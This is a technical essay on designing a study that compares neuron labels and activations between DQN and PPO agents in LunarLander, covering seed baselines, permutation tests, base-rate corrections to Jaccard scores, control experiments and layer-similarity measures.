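If the CartPole result carries over, both agents should have neurons with one-sided labels such as "right of the pad", because both have to choose between the side engines. The DQN agent should also have more neurons whose labels stay the same when left and right are swapped, such as "far left of the pad OR far right of the pad", because being far from the pad lowers the value equally on either side.

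Neuron 19 in Jiang and colleagues' agent has the label "left leg down AND right leg down", which is also unchanged by reflection. But this label is useful for both choosing actions and estimating value, because a craft with both legs on the ground should normally stop firing its engines. Finding it in both agents would therefore not be surprising under either objective.

CartPole may understate the difference between Q-networks and actors. Its agent gets 1 point for every step the pole stays up, so with a discount factor of 0.99, nearly every state from which a good agent can recover has a value close to 100. Values in LunarLander vary much more, from a craft about to crash to one about to land, so a Q-network has to represent more information that an actor doesn't need.

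## Choosing the agents and the states to compare

To find out whether neuron labels depend on the algorithm or on the action space, a researcher needs agents that differ in only one of the two. Jiang and colleagues changed both at once in LunarLander, and the more detailed comparisons of DQN and PPO used only discrete actions. Agents can also differ in less visible ways, such as their activation functions and the states they tend to visit, and these differences can make identical neurons look different.

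### Four cells and a seed baseline

The simplest design is to train both kinds of algorithm on both versions of LunarLander. This gives four cells, each a group of agents that differ only in their random seed.

| | Discrete actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based | DQN, 4 actions | DQN, throttles divided into a grid |
| Policy-gradient | PPO, 4 actions | PPO, 2 throttle values |

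Comparing the two cells in a column shows the effect of the algorithm, and comparing the two cells in a row shows the effect of the action space. The published claim is based on the top left and bottom right cells.

Even agents in the same cell won't have identical labels, because they start from different random weights and learn from different flights. Their average similarity is the seed baseline, and other similarities are hard to interpret without it. As an invented example, suppose a researcher measures similarity as the share of one agent's neurons whose label also occurs in the other agent, and gets these averages.

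| Agents compared | What differs | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same cell | Seed only | 0.60 |
| PPO discrete and PPO continuous | Action space | 0.58 |
| DQN discrete and PPO discrete | Algorithm | 0.40 |
| DQN discrete and PPO continuous | Both | 0.39 |

Two seeds of the same agent only reach a similarity of 0.60, and PPO agents with different action spaces reach 0.58, so the action space has hardly mattered for PPO. Changing the algorithm lowers the similarity to 0.40, and changing the action space as well lowers it only to 0.39. With only the last row, the researcher couldn't tell which change was responsible, or whether 0.39 was low at all.

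The action space might still matter for DQN even if it doesn't for PPO. Checking this requires the top right cell, which is the hardest to fill.

### A value-based agent with throttles

Standard DQN needs a list of actions. The version in Stable-Baselines3, a popular reinforcement learning library, doesn't accept continuous actions or actions that consist of several separate choices, such as one setting for each throttle. The researcher therefore has to list every combination of throttle settings as a separate action.

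An evenly spaced grid fills much of that list with duplicate actions. Setting each throttle to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gives 25 combinations. But according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the main engine is off at both −1 and −0.5, and the side engines are off at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. That leaves four different results for the main engine and three for the side engines, so the 25 actions have only 12 different effects. A better grid uses −1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 for the main engine (off, 60%, 80% and 100% power) and −1, −0.75, 0, 0.75 and 1 for the side engines, which gives 20 actions with different effects.

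This agent can do nearly everything a continuous agent can, including firing two engines at once, and the coarse steps should barely hurt performance because the best plan uses full power or none. But it still outputs Q-values, 20 instead of 4, whereas continuous PPO outputs two means. A difference between these two groups could therefore come from the output format as well as the algorithm. A fifth group, PPO with the same 20 actions, would separate these two causes because it differs from the DQN grid agents only in the algorithm and from continuous PPO mainly in the output format.

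The alternative is DDPG, or its successor TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. Both output continuous throttle values, but they use an actor network, which makes them less different from PPO. The actor learns from how the critic's estimate changes as the action changes. Adding the same constant to the estimates for every action in a state doesn't affect how they change with the action, so this actor, like PPO's, doesn't need to represent how good a state is.

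The DDPG critic does estimate returns, but it takes the action as an input along with the state. Its neurons therefore don't have a single activation for each state unless the researcher fixes the action, for example by always using the one the actor chooses. DQN's hidden neurons depend on the state alone, which makes DQN on a grid the better choice for the main comparison. TD3 could serve as an extra check, with separate results for its actor and its critics.

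### What to hold equal

Default settings differ between algorithms. For inputs that are a list of numbers, Stable-Baselines3 gives PPO and DQN two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and TD3 and DDPG two layers of 400 and 300 (*Policy Networks*). Jiang and colleagues found that labels fit less well in wider networks, so a TD3 agent with default settings would probably get lower Jaccard scores because of its width alone. The library also clips PPO's throttle values to the permitted range but passes TD3's and DDPG's through tanh.

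All the agents should come from one library, because different implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025), Hundal, Xiao and colleagues ran five versions of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three versions beat human players in half of their runs, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. When they repeated an earlier study with a different version of DDPG, two of the three results they checked were reversed. These experiments measured only scores, but agents that play so differently are unlikely to have the same neurons.

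Some of the causes were small. For example, DQN starts to reduce its random exploration immediately in one library but waits in another. The simulator version can also differ between agents. Jiang and colleagues trained DQN on version 3 of LunarLander and PPO on version 2. Version 3 widened the official ranges of position, velocity and angle, and fixed a bug that made the simulator's behaviour vary unpredictably. These changes may not have affected the labels, but using one version for all agents rules out any such effect.

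Two agents can both reach the 200 points that count as a solution, even if one averages 205 and the other 280. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) compared seven algorithms on 55 Atari games and also had to deal with unequal scores. With noise added to the screen, the methods that search for a policy directly lost a smaller share of their score than the value-based ones. This result was hard to interpret because the value-based methods had played better to begin with.

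For the algorithms they trained themselves, they therefore saved networks after set training times, after set numbers of game frames, and when the agents reached human-level scores. A LunarLander study could use each agent's first saved network to average 250 points over 100 attempts. That average is partly luck, so the researcher should check it with another 100 attempts. The researcher should also report how many agents never reached the target, and repeat the analysis with the final networks in case the neurons keep changing after the score has settled.

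DQN networks often use ReLU as their activation function, while PPO code often defaults to tanh. ARLBench, a library for research on training settings, uses tanh for PPO, and so does an RLlib library configuration posted in the forum thread *What is the default PPO network architecture?* A researcher who accepts the defaults may therefore end up comparing ReLU neurons with tanh neurons.

The labelling method counts a neuron as off unless its activation is above zero, which means different things for ReLU and tanh. A ReLU neuron that is off adds nothing to the next layer, but a tanh neuron that is off outputs a negative number. With an output weight of 2, a tanh activation of 0.76 adds 1.52 to the next layer and an activation of −0.76 subtracts 1.52, so the neuron has just as much influence when it counts as off.

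A tanh neuron's sign is also arbitrary, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Reversing the signs of all its input weights, its bias and its output weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but the neuron is now on in the states where it was off. The neuron in the earlier ten-state example was on in states 1 to 4, and its label, "left leg down AND right leg down", had a score of 3/4, or 0.75. If it were a tanh neuron, reversing its signs would turn it on in states 5 to 10 instead. Its best label would then be "NOT (left leg down AND right leg down)", which is true in states 4 to 10, with a score of 6/7, or about 0.86.

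Two agents could therefore have neurons that do the same job but have opposite labels and different scores. With tanh, the researcher would have to try both signs for every neuron, so using ReLU in all the agents is simpler. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* used ReLU for both DQN and PPO in its maze and CartPole experiments. Stable-Baselines3 lets users choose the activation function with one setting.

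Jiang and colleagues labelled neurons in the second of three hidden layers. In a network with only two hidden layers, the second is the last before the output, so its neurons are likely to be more closely tied to the actions. The networks should therefore have the same number of layers, and the researcher should decide in advance which layer the main result will come from.

For LunarLander, whose input is eight numbers, Stable-Baselines3 gives PPO's actor and critic separate hidden layers, so each PPO agent has two sets of neurons to compare with DQN's. If training objectives shape neurons as expected, DQN should share more of its value-tracking neurons with the critic and more of its action-choosing neurons with the actor. Mixing the two sets would hide this difference. The main comparison should use the actor, because it controls the lander.

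### The same neuron in different states

Two agents with the same score can fly differently. One might drop quickly and brake late, while the other might hover above the pad before landing. If the researcher records each agent only during its own flights, even identical neurons can seem to behave differently.

Suppose both agents have a neuron that is on whenever the height is below 0.6, and the closest concept in the vocabulary is "height below 0.5". The Jaccard score is then the number of states below 0.5 divided by the number below 0.6.

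| 10,000 states from | Below 0.5 | From 0.5 to 0.6 | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that drops quickly | 3,000 | 200 | 3,000 / 3,200 = 0.94 |
| The agent that hovers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 / 3,000 = 0.33 |

The neuron and the concept are the same in both rows, but the scores are so far apart that the search might well choose a different formula for the hovering agent. The researcher would then report a difference between two identical neurons.

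Such and colleagues showed that real agents visit different states in Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen. They compared A2C, ES and Ape-X. ES is an evolutionary method that tries random changes to a network's weights and moves towards those that raise the score. Ape-X is a value-based method, a version of DQN that collects experience with hundreds of copies of the agent at once.

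The agents' hidden layers weren't directly comparable, so Such and colleagues used the game's memory, whose 1,024 bits mean the same thing for every agent. They placed the memory states from all the agents on one two-dimensional map, where similar states lie close together. A2C and ES visited similar regions, and Ape-X visited a different one. Videos showed that this was because the A2C and ES agents dived to the bottom and shot fish until they ran out of oxygen, while the value-based agents had learned to surface.

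The Seaquest map shows one game per trained agent, and maps of this kind can distort distances. But Such and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess from a single frame which algorithm was playing. Its average score ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 across 13 games, where 1 is perfect. These scores may be somewhat too high because the test frames seem to have come from the same agents as the training frames, so the classifier could have learned to recognise individual agents.

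The same check is easy to run in LunarLander. The researcher would train a classifier to predict from the eight state variables which of the four cells an agent came from, then test it on agents left out of training. Accuracy of about 25% would mean that agents from different cells visit much the same states. Much higher accuracy would mean that labels from each agent's own flights aren't comparable.

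### One pool of states for every agent

The remedy is to record all the agents in the same states. The activations in these networks depend only on the current state, so an agent doesn't have to reach a state itself. The researcher can feed any state, as eight numbers, into the agent's network and read off the activations.

If she drew the eight numbers at random, many combinations would be impossible or irrelevant in LunarLander, such as a craft high above the ground with both legs touching it. States from real flights avoid this problem, though Halvagal and colleagues did use 500 random states for CartPole.

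With 20 agents, each can contribute 500 states to a pool of 10,000. Taking ten random states from each of an agent's 50 flights gives long and short flights the same weight, so an agent that hovers for 600 steps doesn't fill the pool with hovering. Taking the same number of states from each agent also prevents any cell from dominating the pool.

For any one agent, 95% of the states in the pool come from other agents. Some of these states may be unlike any the agent encountered in training, and its neurons may respond to them in ways unrelated to how it flies. A second analysis should therefore use only states that all the agents visit.

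One way to find these states is to keep a state from the pool only if every agent has come close to it. "Close" could mean having the same leg contacts and differing by less than half a standard deviation in each of the six continuous variables. The search should cover each agent's complete flight records, since 500 states are too few to show everywhere an agent has been.

Most of the remaining states will probably come from the start and end of the flight, because every attempt begins at the top centre and every good one ends at rest on the ground. Very few may come from the middle, where agents have the most freedom. The researcher should report how many states remain and which phases they come from.

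If two agents are similar in the shared states but not in the full pool, they differ mainly in situations that at least one of them rarely meets. Similarity in the full pool but not in the shared states may come from coarse distinctions that almost any network would make, such as whether the agent is in the air or on the ground.

### Neurons that never fire

Some ReLU neurons are off in every state. Two such neurons have the same activations, so a careless comparison would count them as a perfect match. If two 64-neuron layers each have ten of these neurons, this adds ten false matches, or 16% of the layer. The researcher should leave these neurons out of the matching but report how many each agent has. Without those counts, an agent whose 20 working neurons all have good labels would look better explained than one with good labels for 50 of its 60 working neurons.

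Jiang and colleagues also leave out neurons that are on in 5% of the states or fewer. In a pool of 10,000 states drawn equally from 20 agents, each agent's flights supply 500 states, or 5%. The limit would therefore exclude a neuron that is on in all 500 of its own agent's states and in none of the others, even though it might be a clear sign that the agents differ. A limit of 1%, or 100 states, would keep it. Neurons below that limit are worth listing separately, because a neuron that is on only just before a crash could be both rare and important.

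### How many agents, and how to count them

Five seeds in each of the four cells make 20 agents, which gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Each cell contains ten pairs, and these 40 same-cell pairs form the seed baseline. In the other 150 pairs, the agents come from different cells, with 25 pairs for each of the six combinations of two cells.

These pairs aren't independent. If one DQN agent learned something odd, it would affect all five of its pairs with the agents of another cell and four of the ten pairs within its own cell. A standard significance test would wrongly treat those nine pairs as separate pieces of evidence.

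A permutation test avoids this by shuffling agents instead of pairs. To compare two cells of five agents, the researcher takes these steps.

1. She subtracts the average similarity of the 25 pairs between the cells from that of the 20 pairs within them.
2. She divides the ten agents into two groups of five in every other possible way and calculates the same difference each time.
3. She counts the divisions, including the real one, that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Their share of all divisions is the p-value.

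There are 252 ways to choose five agents out of ten, but swapping the names of the two groups changes nothing, so only 126 divisions are distinct. If three of these give a difference at least as large as the real one, p is 3/126, or about 0.024. The lowest possible p is 1/126, and this minimum depends heavily on the number of seeds.

| Seeds per cell | Distinct divisions | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|---|
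| 3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 |

With three seeds per cell, even the clearest difference can't reach the usual 0.05 significance level. Such and colleagues had at least three runs per algorithm and game, so a test on a single game with only three runs of each algorithm would have this problem. The main maze experiment of Halvagal and colleagues compared one DQN network with one PPO network, which is too few for such a test.

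Five seeds per cell are barely enough to compare all six pairs of cells. A common correction for multiple tests divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0083. The lowest possible p-value is 0.0079, so a difference would be significant only if it were the most extreme of all 126 divisions. One combined test of the algorithm's effect is more sensitive. It shuffles agents between DQN and PPO separately within each action space and averages the two differences, which allows 126 × 126 = 15,876 distinct arrangements.

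The permutation test can also give a low p-value because agents vary more in one cell than in the other, for example if PPO agents all resemble one another while DQN agents vary a lot. The researcher should report the seed baseline for each cell separately so that she can see this difference before she interprets the average.

A high p-value doesn't show that two cells are alike, because with so few agents the test can easily miss a real difference. The original claim was that DQN and PPO gave similar results, so the researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference still counts as similar. She might require the similarity between cells to be no more than 0.05 below the seed baseline. In the invented example, the two PPO cells would meet this requirement, with a gap of 0.02, but DQN and PPO with discrete actions would not, with a gap of 0.20. Averages from five agents per cell are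 imprecise, so confirming a gap as small as 0.02 would probably take many more seeds than detecting one of 0.20.

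## Checking that a label is better than chance

Once the researcher has chosen the agents and states, she can label every neuron. But the search always returns its best formula, even for a neuron unrelated to any concept in the vocabulary, so she needs to know how high such a neuron would score.

### Neurons that are nearly always on

Suppose a neuron is on in a share p of the states, a formula is true in a share q, and the two are unrelated. Both hold in a share pq of the states, and at least one holds in p + q − pq, so the expected Jaccard score is about

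J = pq / (p + q − pq)

| Neuron and formula each on in | Expected score if unrelated |
|---|---|
| 10% of states | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.90 |

A score of 0.90 can therefore mean a nearly perfect label or no relationship at all, depending on how often the neuron is on.

For a given neuron, the expected score rises with q and reaches p when the formula is true in every state. The search can easily build such a formula. For example, "NOT X₁ OR NOT X₂" is always true because horizontal position can't be in two intervals at once. If the search were exhaustive, a neuron that is on in 90% of the states would always get a label with a score of at least 0.90.

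A simple correction measures how far the score rises above this floor:

corrected score = (J − p) / (1 − p)

The corrected score is 0 for a formula that is always true and 1 for a perfect match. The correction makes little difference for neurons that are rarely on. For example, a neuron that is on in 6% of the states and has a score of 0.50 has a corrected score of 0.47.

Neuron 41 in Jiang and colleagues' LunarLander agent has a score of 0.999 with a broad five-term formula. They don't report the share of states in which the neuron is on, and the corrected score depends heavily on that share.

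| If neuron 41 is on in | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 60% of states | 0.998 |
| 99% | 0.90 |
| 99.9% | 0 |

The bottom row is probably unrealistic. Neuron 19 is on almost exactly when both legs are down, and Jiang and colleagues analysed only neurons that are on in more than 5% of states. If they kept this rule in the later version, both legs are down in roughly 5% of states or more. If neuron 41 detects craft that are high up or moving fast, as they suggest, it should be off in those states. It would then be on in at most about 95% of states, and its corrected score would be at least 0.98.

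Even so, the score wouldn't show that all five terms matter. If "NOT right leg down" alone scored 0.97, the other four terms would add only 0.03, and "in the air" would describe the neuron almost as well as "high-energy". Reporting the best score at each formula length would show how much the extra terms add.

### How reliable is the Jaccard score?

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring how well a concept matches a neuron. They took concepts that matched a neuron well and corrupted their labels in two ways. In the missing labels test, they removed the label from a random half of the examples that had it. In the extra labels test, they added the label to random examples until about twice as many had it. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

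The Jaccard score fell for 93.6% of the neurons in the missing labels test and 99.8% in the extra labels test. Only five scores passed, including Jaccard and correlation. Accuracy, the share of examples where neuron and concept agree, fell for 24% and 70% of the neurons, because in most examples the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive. This supports the choice of Jaccard over accuracy.

However, we can learn little from these tests about neurons that are on most of the time. The simulated neurons were on in 0.01% to 49.9% of the examples. For real neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues typically counted only a top fraction of activations as on, whereas Jiang and colleagues count everything above zero. The extra labels test can't double the number of examples with the concept if more than half already have it. For a neuron that is on in 95% of the states, replacing a correct formula with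 one that is always true, the broadest possible mistake, lowers the score only from 1 to 0.95.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well different scores identified the right concept for neurons whose function they already knew. Correlation averaged 0.88 and Jaccard 0.81, where 1 is perfect. They suggest correlation did better because it uses the full activation, whereas Jaccard needs a cutoff, and no single cutoff suits every neuron. Most of these neurons were in output layers, so the ranking may not hold for neurons in hidden layers.

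Correlation also has an expected value of 0 for an unrelated formula, however often the neuron is on, and it solves the sign problem of tanh neurons. In the ten-state example, the correlation between the activation and "both legs down" is 0.88, and reversing the neuron's sign only changes this to −0.88. A study could still use the Jaccard score for the search, so that its labels stay comparable with the published ones, and report the correlation next to it.

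### How the search raises scores

Even without NOT, the 26 atomic concepts can form 26⁵ × 2⁴, or about 190 million, five-term formulas. With so many candidates, some will fit a neuron well by chance.

The size of this effect depends on the number of independent states. Suppose a neuron is on in a random half of the states and every formula is true in half of them, so each formula's expected score is 0.33. If the 190 million formulas behaved like independent guesses, the best one would score about 0.36 on 10,000 independent states and about 0.64 on 100. These figures are too high for a real search, because formulas overlap and beam search tries only a small fraction of them. But successive states of one flight are nearly identical, so 10,000 states from a few dozen flights may contain far less information than 10,000 independent ones.

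*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a famous case of the same problem. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, it found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

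One correction appears in *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which tests whether a neuron favours one concept over the others. For each concept, the method measures how unusual the neuron's association with it is compared with that of other neurons. The neuron's selectivity, s, is one concept's share of the total over all C concepts. If the neuron has no real preference, the probability of a selectivity of at least s is

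p-value = (1 − s)^(C − 1)

With 26 concepts and a selectivity of 0.2, this probability is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.004. That is low for a single pair, but 64 neurons and 26 concepts make 1,664 pairs, so about six of them would reach this level by chance. The calculation also assumes that the concepts are independent. LunarLander's intervals aren't, since a craft in one altitude band can't be in another, and formulas that share terms are even less independent.

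A simpler remedy is to search for labels in half of the flights and score them on held-out states from the other half. The researcher should split by flight, because otherwise nearly identical neighbouring states end up in both halves. If a label scores 0.80 in the search half and 0.60 in the other, only the 0.60 should count. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend separate data for finding and scoring explanations, while Jiang and colleagues' published algorithm returns the score from the states it searched. Held-out states still don't correct for the base rate, because a formula that is always true scores p in both halves.

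### The same neurons with new labels

The two versions of the paper by Jiang and colleagues happen to provide a test of how much labels depend on the vocabulary. In both versions, neuron 5 of the LunarLander agent has an activation of 4.00 in one state and −4.48 after the craft moves to a horizontal position of −0.24. A retrained network would be unlikely to have the same neuron at the same index, let alone with the same activations to two decimals. The two versions therefore probably describe one network, although Jiang and colleagues don't confirm this.

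The formula for neuron 5 is nevertheless different. In the later version it is X₄, which means a horizontal position above 0.23. The first version's hand-written vocabulary had its closest boundary at 0.25 and divided the region beyond that into smaller intervals, so a similar label needed at least two terms.

Other labels changed too.

| Neuron | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| 19, LunarLander | Left leg down OR right leg down | Left leg down AND right leg down |
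| 41, LunarLander | Tilt between −0.15 and 0.15, combined with NOT left leg down | Five-term formula, interpreted as "high-energy" |
| 13, Blackjack | Sum is 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 | Sum is at most 10 |

The later label for neuron 13 includes sums of 4 and 5, which the five-term limit had probably kept out of the first one. (The later table may simply use shorthand.)

The change in neuron 41's label is more serious, because Jiang and colleagues described the neuron as part of the attitude control system in the first version and as an energy detector in the later one. Both formulas are probably true during much of a normal flight, when the craft is nearly upright and off the ground. If so, both could fit the neuron quite well, and the choice between them would depend on which intervals the vocabulary happened to contain.

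Neuron 19 is harder to explain, because both vocabularies contain the two leg contacts. If the network is the same, the states may have changed. The AND and OR labels differ only when exactly one leg is down. Suppose both legs are down in 1,000 states and the neuron is on in all of them. Suppose exactly one leg is down in another 100.

| One-leg states where the neuron is on | Score with AND | Score with OR |
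|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.984 | 0.924 |
| 60 | 0.943 | 0.964 |

The label switches when the neuron is on in about half of the one-leg states. A new sample with different kinds of touchdown could move that share past the threshold, but going from one row to the other would take a large change. One of the versions may also contain a mistake.

A proper vocabulary test would take one saved network and one set of states, label each neuron with both vocabularies, and compare the formulas by the states in which they are true, because formulas with different wording can be true in nearly the same states. For example, if horizontal positions vary evenly between −1 and 1, "above 0.23" and "above 0.25" overlap by 0.97. Counting only identical formulas as matches would miss this, even if both formulas described the same neuron in the same network.

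### One vocabulary for all agents

If the cut points come from each agent's own value estimates, the same label can cover different regions for different agents. For example, X₄ could mean horizontal positions above 0.23 for one agent and above 0.40 for another. If positions are evenly spread, the second region covers only 0.60/0.77, or 0.78, of the first.

The researcher should therefore derive one vocabulary from all the agents together.

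1. She records every agent's value estimates in the states set aside for the search, using the critic for PPO.
2. She rescales each agent's estimates to the same mean and spread. Variance grows with the square of the spread, so an agent whose estimates vary twice as much would otherwise count four times as much.
3. She picks the cuts that give the largest variance reduction, added up over all agents.
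4. She fixes these cuts before labelling any neuron.

A joint vocabulary still has a bias, because it divides states by value, which a DQN has to represent and a PPO actor doesn't. DQN neurons may get higher scores for this reason alone. A second vocabulary should therefore not depend on value. For example, it could split each variable into four intervals that each contain a quarter of the states, which would also give all the intervals the same base rate. If DQN and PPO agents look alike with one vocabulary but not with the other, the result is at least partly due to the choice of vocabulary.

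### Five controls

The corrected score and the second vocabulary deal with two sources of misleading results. Three more controls repeat the whole search after changing the activations or the network.

| Control | What changes | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled activations | Which state each activation belongs to | A score that comes only from base rates and the search |
| Untrained network | All weights return to random starting values | A label that needs no training |
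| Random rotation | Each neuron becomes a random mixture of the layer | A fit that any mixture would reach |
| Second vocabulary | The concepts available for labels | A similarity that depends on the choice of concepts |
| Corrected score | The base rate no longer counts | A high score for a neuron that is nearly always on |

Shuffling a neuron's activations leaves it on in as many states as before but breaks its connection to them. If the neuron's real score is 0.96 and its shuffled copies average 0.95, the label explains almost nothing. A stricter test swaps activations between flights but keeps them in time order. Since every good flight ends on the ground, the label "both legs down" would keep part of its score after the swap. Any amount by which the real score exceeds the swapped score reflects the state itself and not only how far the flight has progressed.

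Comparing with the untrained network is especially important in LunarLander because the inputs already include the two leg contacts. When the craft is at rest on the pad, its position, speed and tilt are all close to zero, so even a neuron with random weights will be either on in nearly all of those states or off in nearly all of them. Some untrained neurons will therefore look like landing detectors.

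*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment in which this control changed the conclusion. A simple classifier used the activations of one layer of the language model BERT to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Every layer of the trained model gave results much better than random guessing, but none differed significantly from 100 copies of the network with random weights. In a second experiment, which predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The paper adds that the other layers still contain this information, since much of it is already in the input and is preserved by layers with random weights.

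Likewise, a neuron labeled "both legs down" in an untrained lander network does respond to leg contact, but the label gives no information about what a network learns from DQN or PPO.

The test itself is simple. The researcher computes a score for the trained network, such as the average corrected score over its neurons, and does the same for B untrained ones. If k of them score at least as high, then

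p-value = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 untrained networks the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. A LunarLander network has only a few thousand weights, so 100 copies take little compute. Each copy should have the same layers, activation function and initialization procedure as the trained agent it is compared with.

Random rotation, as in the experiment by Bau and colleagues, tests whether labels fit single neurons better than they fit random mixtures of neurons. If the labels of a lander agent fit equally well after rotation, they describe the layer as a whole, and there is little reason to talk about individual neurons. Mixing also changes how often each unit is on, which affects the Jaccard score, so the researcher should choose cutoffs that keep the mixed units on as often as the original neurons.

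### Noise in the procedure

Even with the same network, labels can change when the researcher draws new states. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured this kind of noise for sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's activations into many simpler features. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score for the most stable benchmarks and 23% for one version of Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which switches features off and measures what this damages.

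Chanin also scored autoencoders repeatedly during training. At some settings, TPP and a related benchmark gave lower scores as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Both checks are easy to repeat on the lander. Labelling one agent several times with different states shows how often its labels change even though the agent is the same, and scoring networks saved during training shows whether labels fit better as the agent learns. If the corrected scores stay flat while the agent goes from crashing to landing, that would suggest the labels mostly reflect the inputs.

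Chanin also tested concepts that should fail. In artificial data with known features, some test concepts combined features that the autoencoder was too small to have learned. A lander study could add a decoy for each of the 26 concepts by shuffling that concept's truth values between flights. The decoys would have the same base rates as the real concepts but no connection to the state. If five-term labels contain an average of 0.5 decoys, about 0.5 real terms per label are probably there by chance too.

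All these controls apply to the similarity between agents as well as to single labels. In the invented results for the four cells, agents that differed only in their seed had a similarity of 0.60, and DQN and PPO with discrete actions had a similarity of 0.40. Suppose untrained networks of the two kinds, labelled in the same way, have a similarity of 0.35. Training would then add 0.25 to the similarity between seeds but only 0.05 to the similarity between DQN and PPO. Most of the 0.40 would come from the inputs, states and vocabulary that the two agents share.

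## Matching neurons between agents without labels

Comparing activations directly avoids the use of labels, which depend on the vocabulary, the search and the cutoff at zero. If a researcher records both agents' activations in the same 10,000 states, each neuron has a list of 10,000 numbers, and she can measure how well one agent's lists match the other's. The definition of a match depends on which differences between the layers the measure ignores.

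### Measures from strict to loose

The strictest measures compare single neurons, usually by their Pearson correlation r, which is 1 if two neurons rise and fall together exactly, even if their averages and scales differ. Suppose agents A and B have two neurons each, with these correlations.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The simplest score averages the best correlation of each of A's N neurons:

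best partner = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ r(i, j)

This gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, but both of A's neurons have the same partner, B1. One-to-one matching allows each neuron only one partner and looks for the pairing π with the highest average:

one-to-one = max over π of (1/N) Σᵢ r(i, π(i))

Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, and the average score is 0.50. The other pairing, A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, averages 0.80, so it is the better one. Two layers of 64 neurons have about 10⁸⁹ possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

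Some researchers count only mutual nearest neighbours, meaning pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match. Here only A1 and B1 qualify, because A2's best match is B1, but B1's best match is A1.

One-to-one matching needs layers of equal size, but agents can differ widely in how many neurons they use. Norton (2026) gives an extreme example in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using Pong agents whose image-processing layers kept their random starting weights. Three agents with the same settings used 5, 7 and 11 of the 64 neurons in the next layer. The agent that used 5 played worse than the other two, so a researcher matching these agents shouldn't simply discard the others' extra neurons.

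Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams (2023) introduced in *Soft Matching Distance*, lets neurons split their weight among several partners:

soft matching = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ r(i, j)

Pᵢⱼ is the weight on the pair formed by neuron i in A and neuron j in B. The weights sum to 1/N_A for each neuron in A and to 1/N_B for each neuron in B, where N_A and N_B are the numbers of neurons. In one of Khosla and Williams' examples, a layer of six neurons combines two unrelated layers of three. When a small layer is compared with the large one, each of its neurons has a total weight of 1/3, but only 1/6 can go to its copy in the large layer. Half of the weight therefore goes to unrelated neurons, and the score is 0.5. The best-partner score against the large layer would be 1 for both small layers, which could suggest that they also match each other.

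The remaining measures compare whole layers. Let X be the table of A's activations, with a row for each state and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same table for B. The researcher first subtracts each neuron's average and rescales both tables to the same overall size. Procrustes analysis then rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible:

Procrustes distance = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

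Q can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If one layer has fewer neurons, the researcher can pad its matrix with columns of zeros.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does without a fit. It calculates how similar each layer makes every pair of states, then compares the two resulting similarity matrices. Neuroscientists developed it to compare brain regions, people and species, and *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* used it for its maze comparison of DQN and PPO. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related and gives a score between 0 and 1:

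CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

Linear prediction is the loosest of these measures. It looks for the table of weights L that best predicts B's neurons from A's:

prediction error = min over L of ‖Y − XL‖

The researcher has to predict each agent's neurons from the other's. If agent A has neurons for leg contact and height but agent B has only one for leg contact, A's neurons predict B's perfectly, but B's can't predict A's height neuron.

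| Measure | What it ignores | Which claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one correlation | The order of the neurons, and each neuron's average and scale | Paired neurons |
| Soft matching | The same, and differences in layer size | Paired neurons, if the layers are equally large |
| Procrustes, CKA, RSA | Any rotation or reflection, and the overall scale | Similar geometry, and shared information if the match is perfect |
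| Linear prediction | Any mixing or stretching that a weighted sum can undo | Shared information |

Whether RSA ignores rotation depends on how it measures the similarity of states. Rotating the layer's activations does not change dot products or cosine similarity. It may change Pearson correlation across neurons, because Pearson correlation subtracts each state's average activation, and rotation can change that average.

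None of these measures can show that labels are good or that paired neurons have the same effect on behaviour. Even perfectly correlated neurons can have different labels, as in the earlier example with the two leg contacts. To claim that the concepts are the same, the researcher also has to check that paired neurons are active in the same states.

### The same layer after a 45-degree turn

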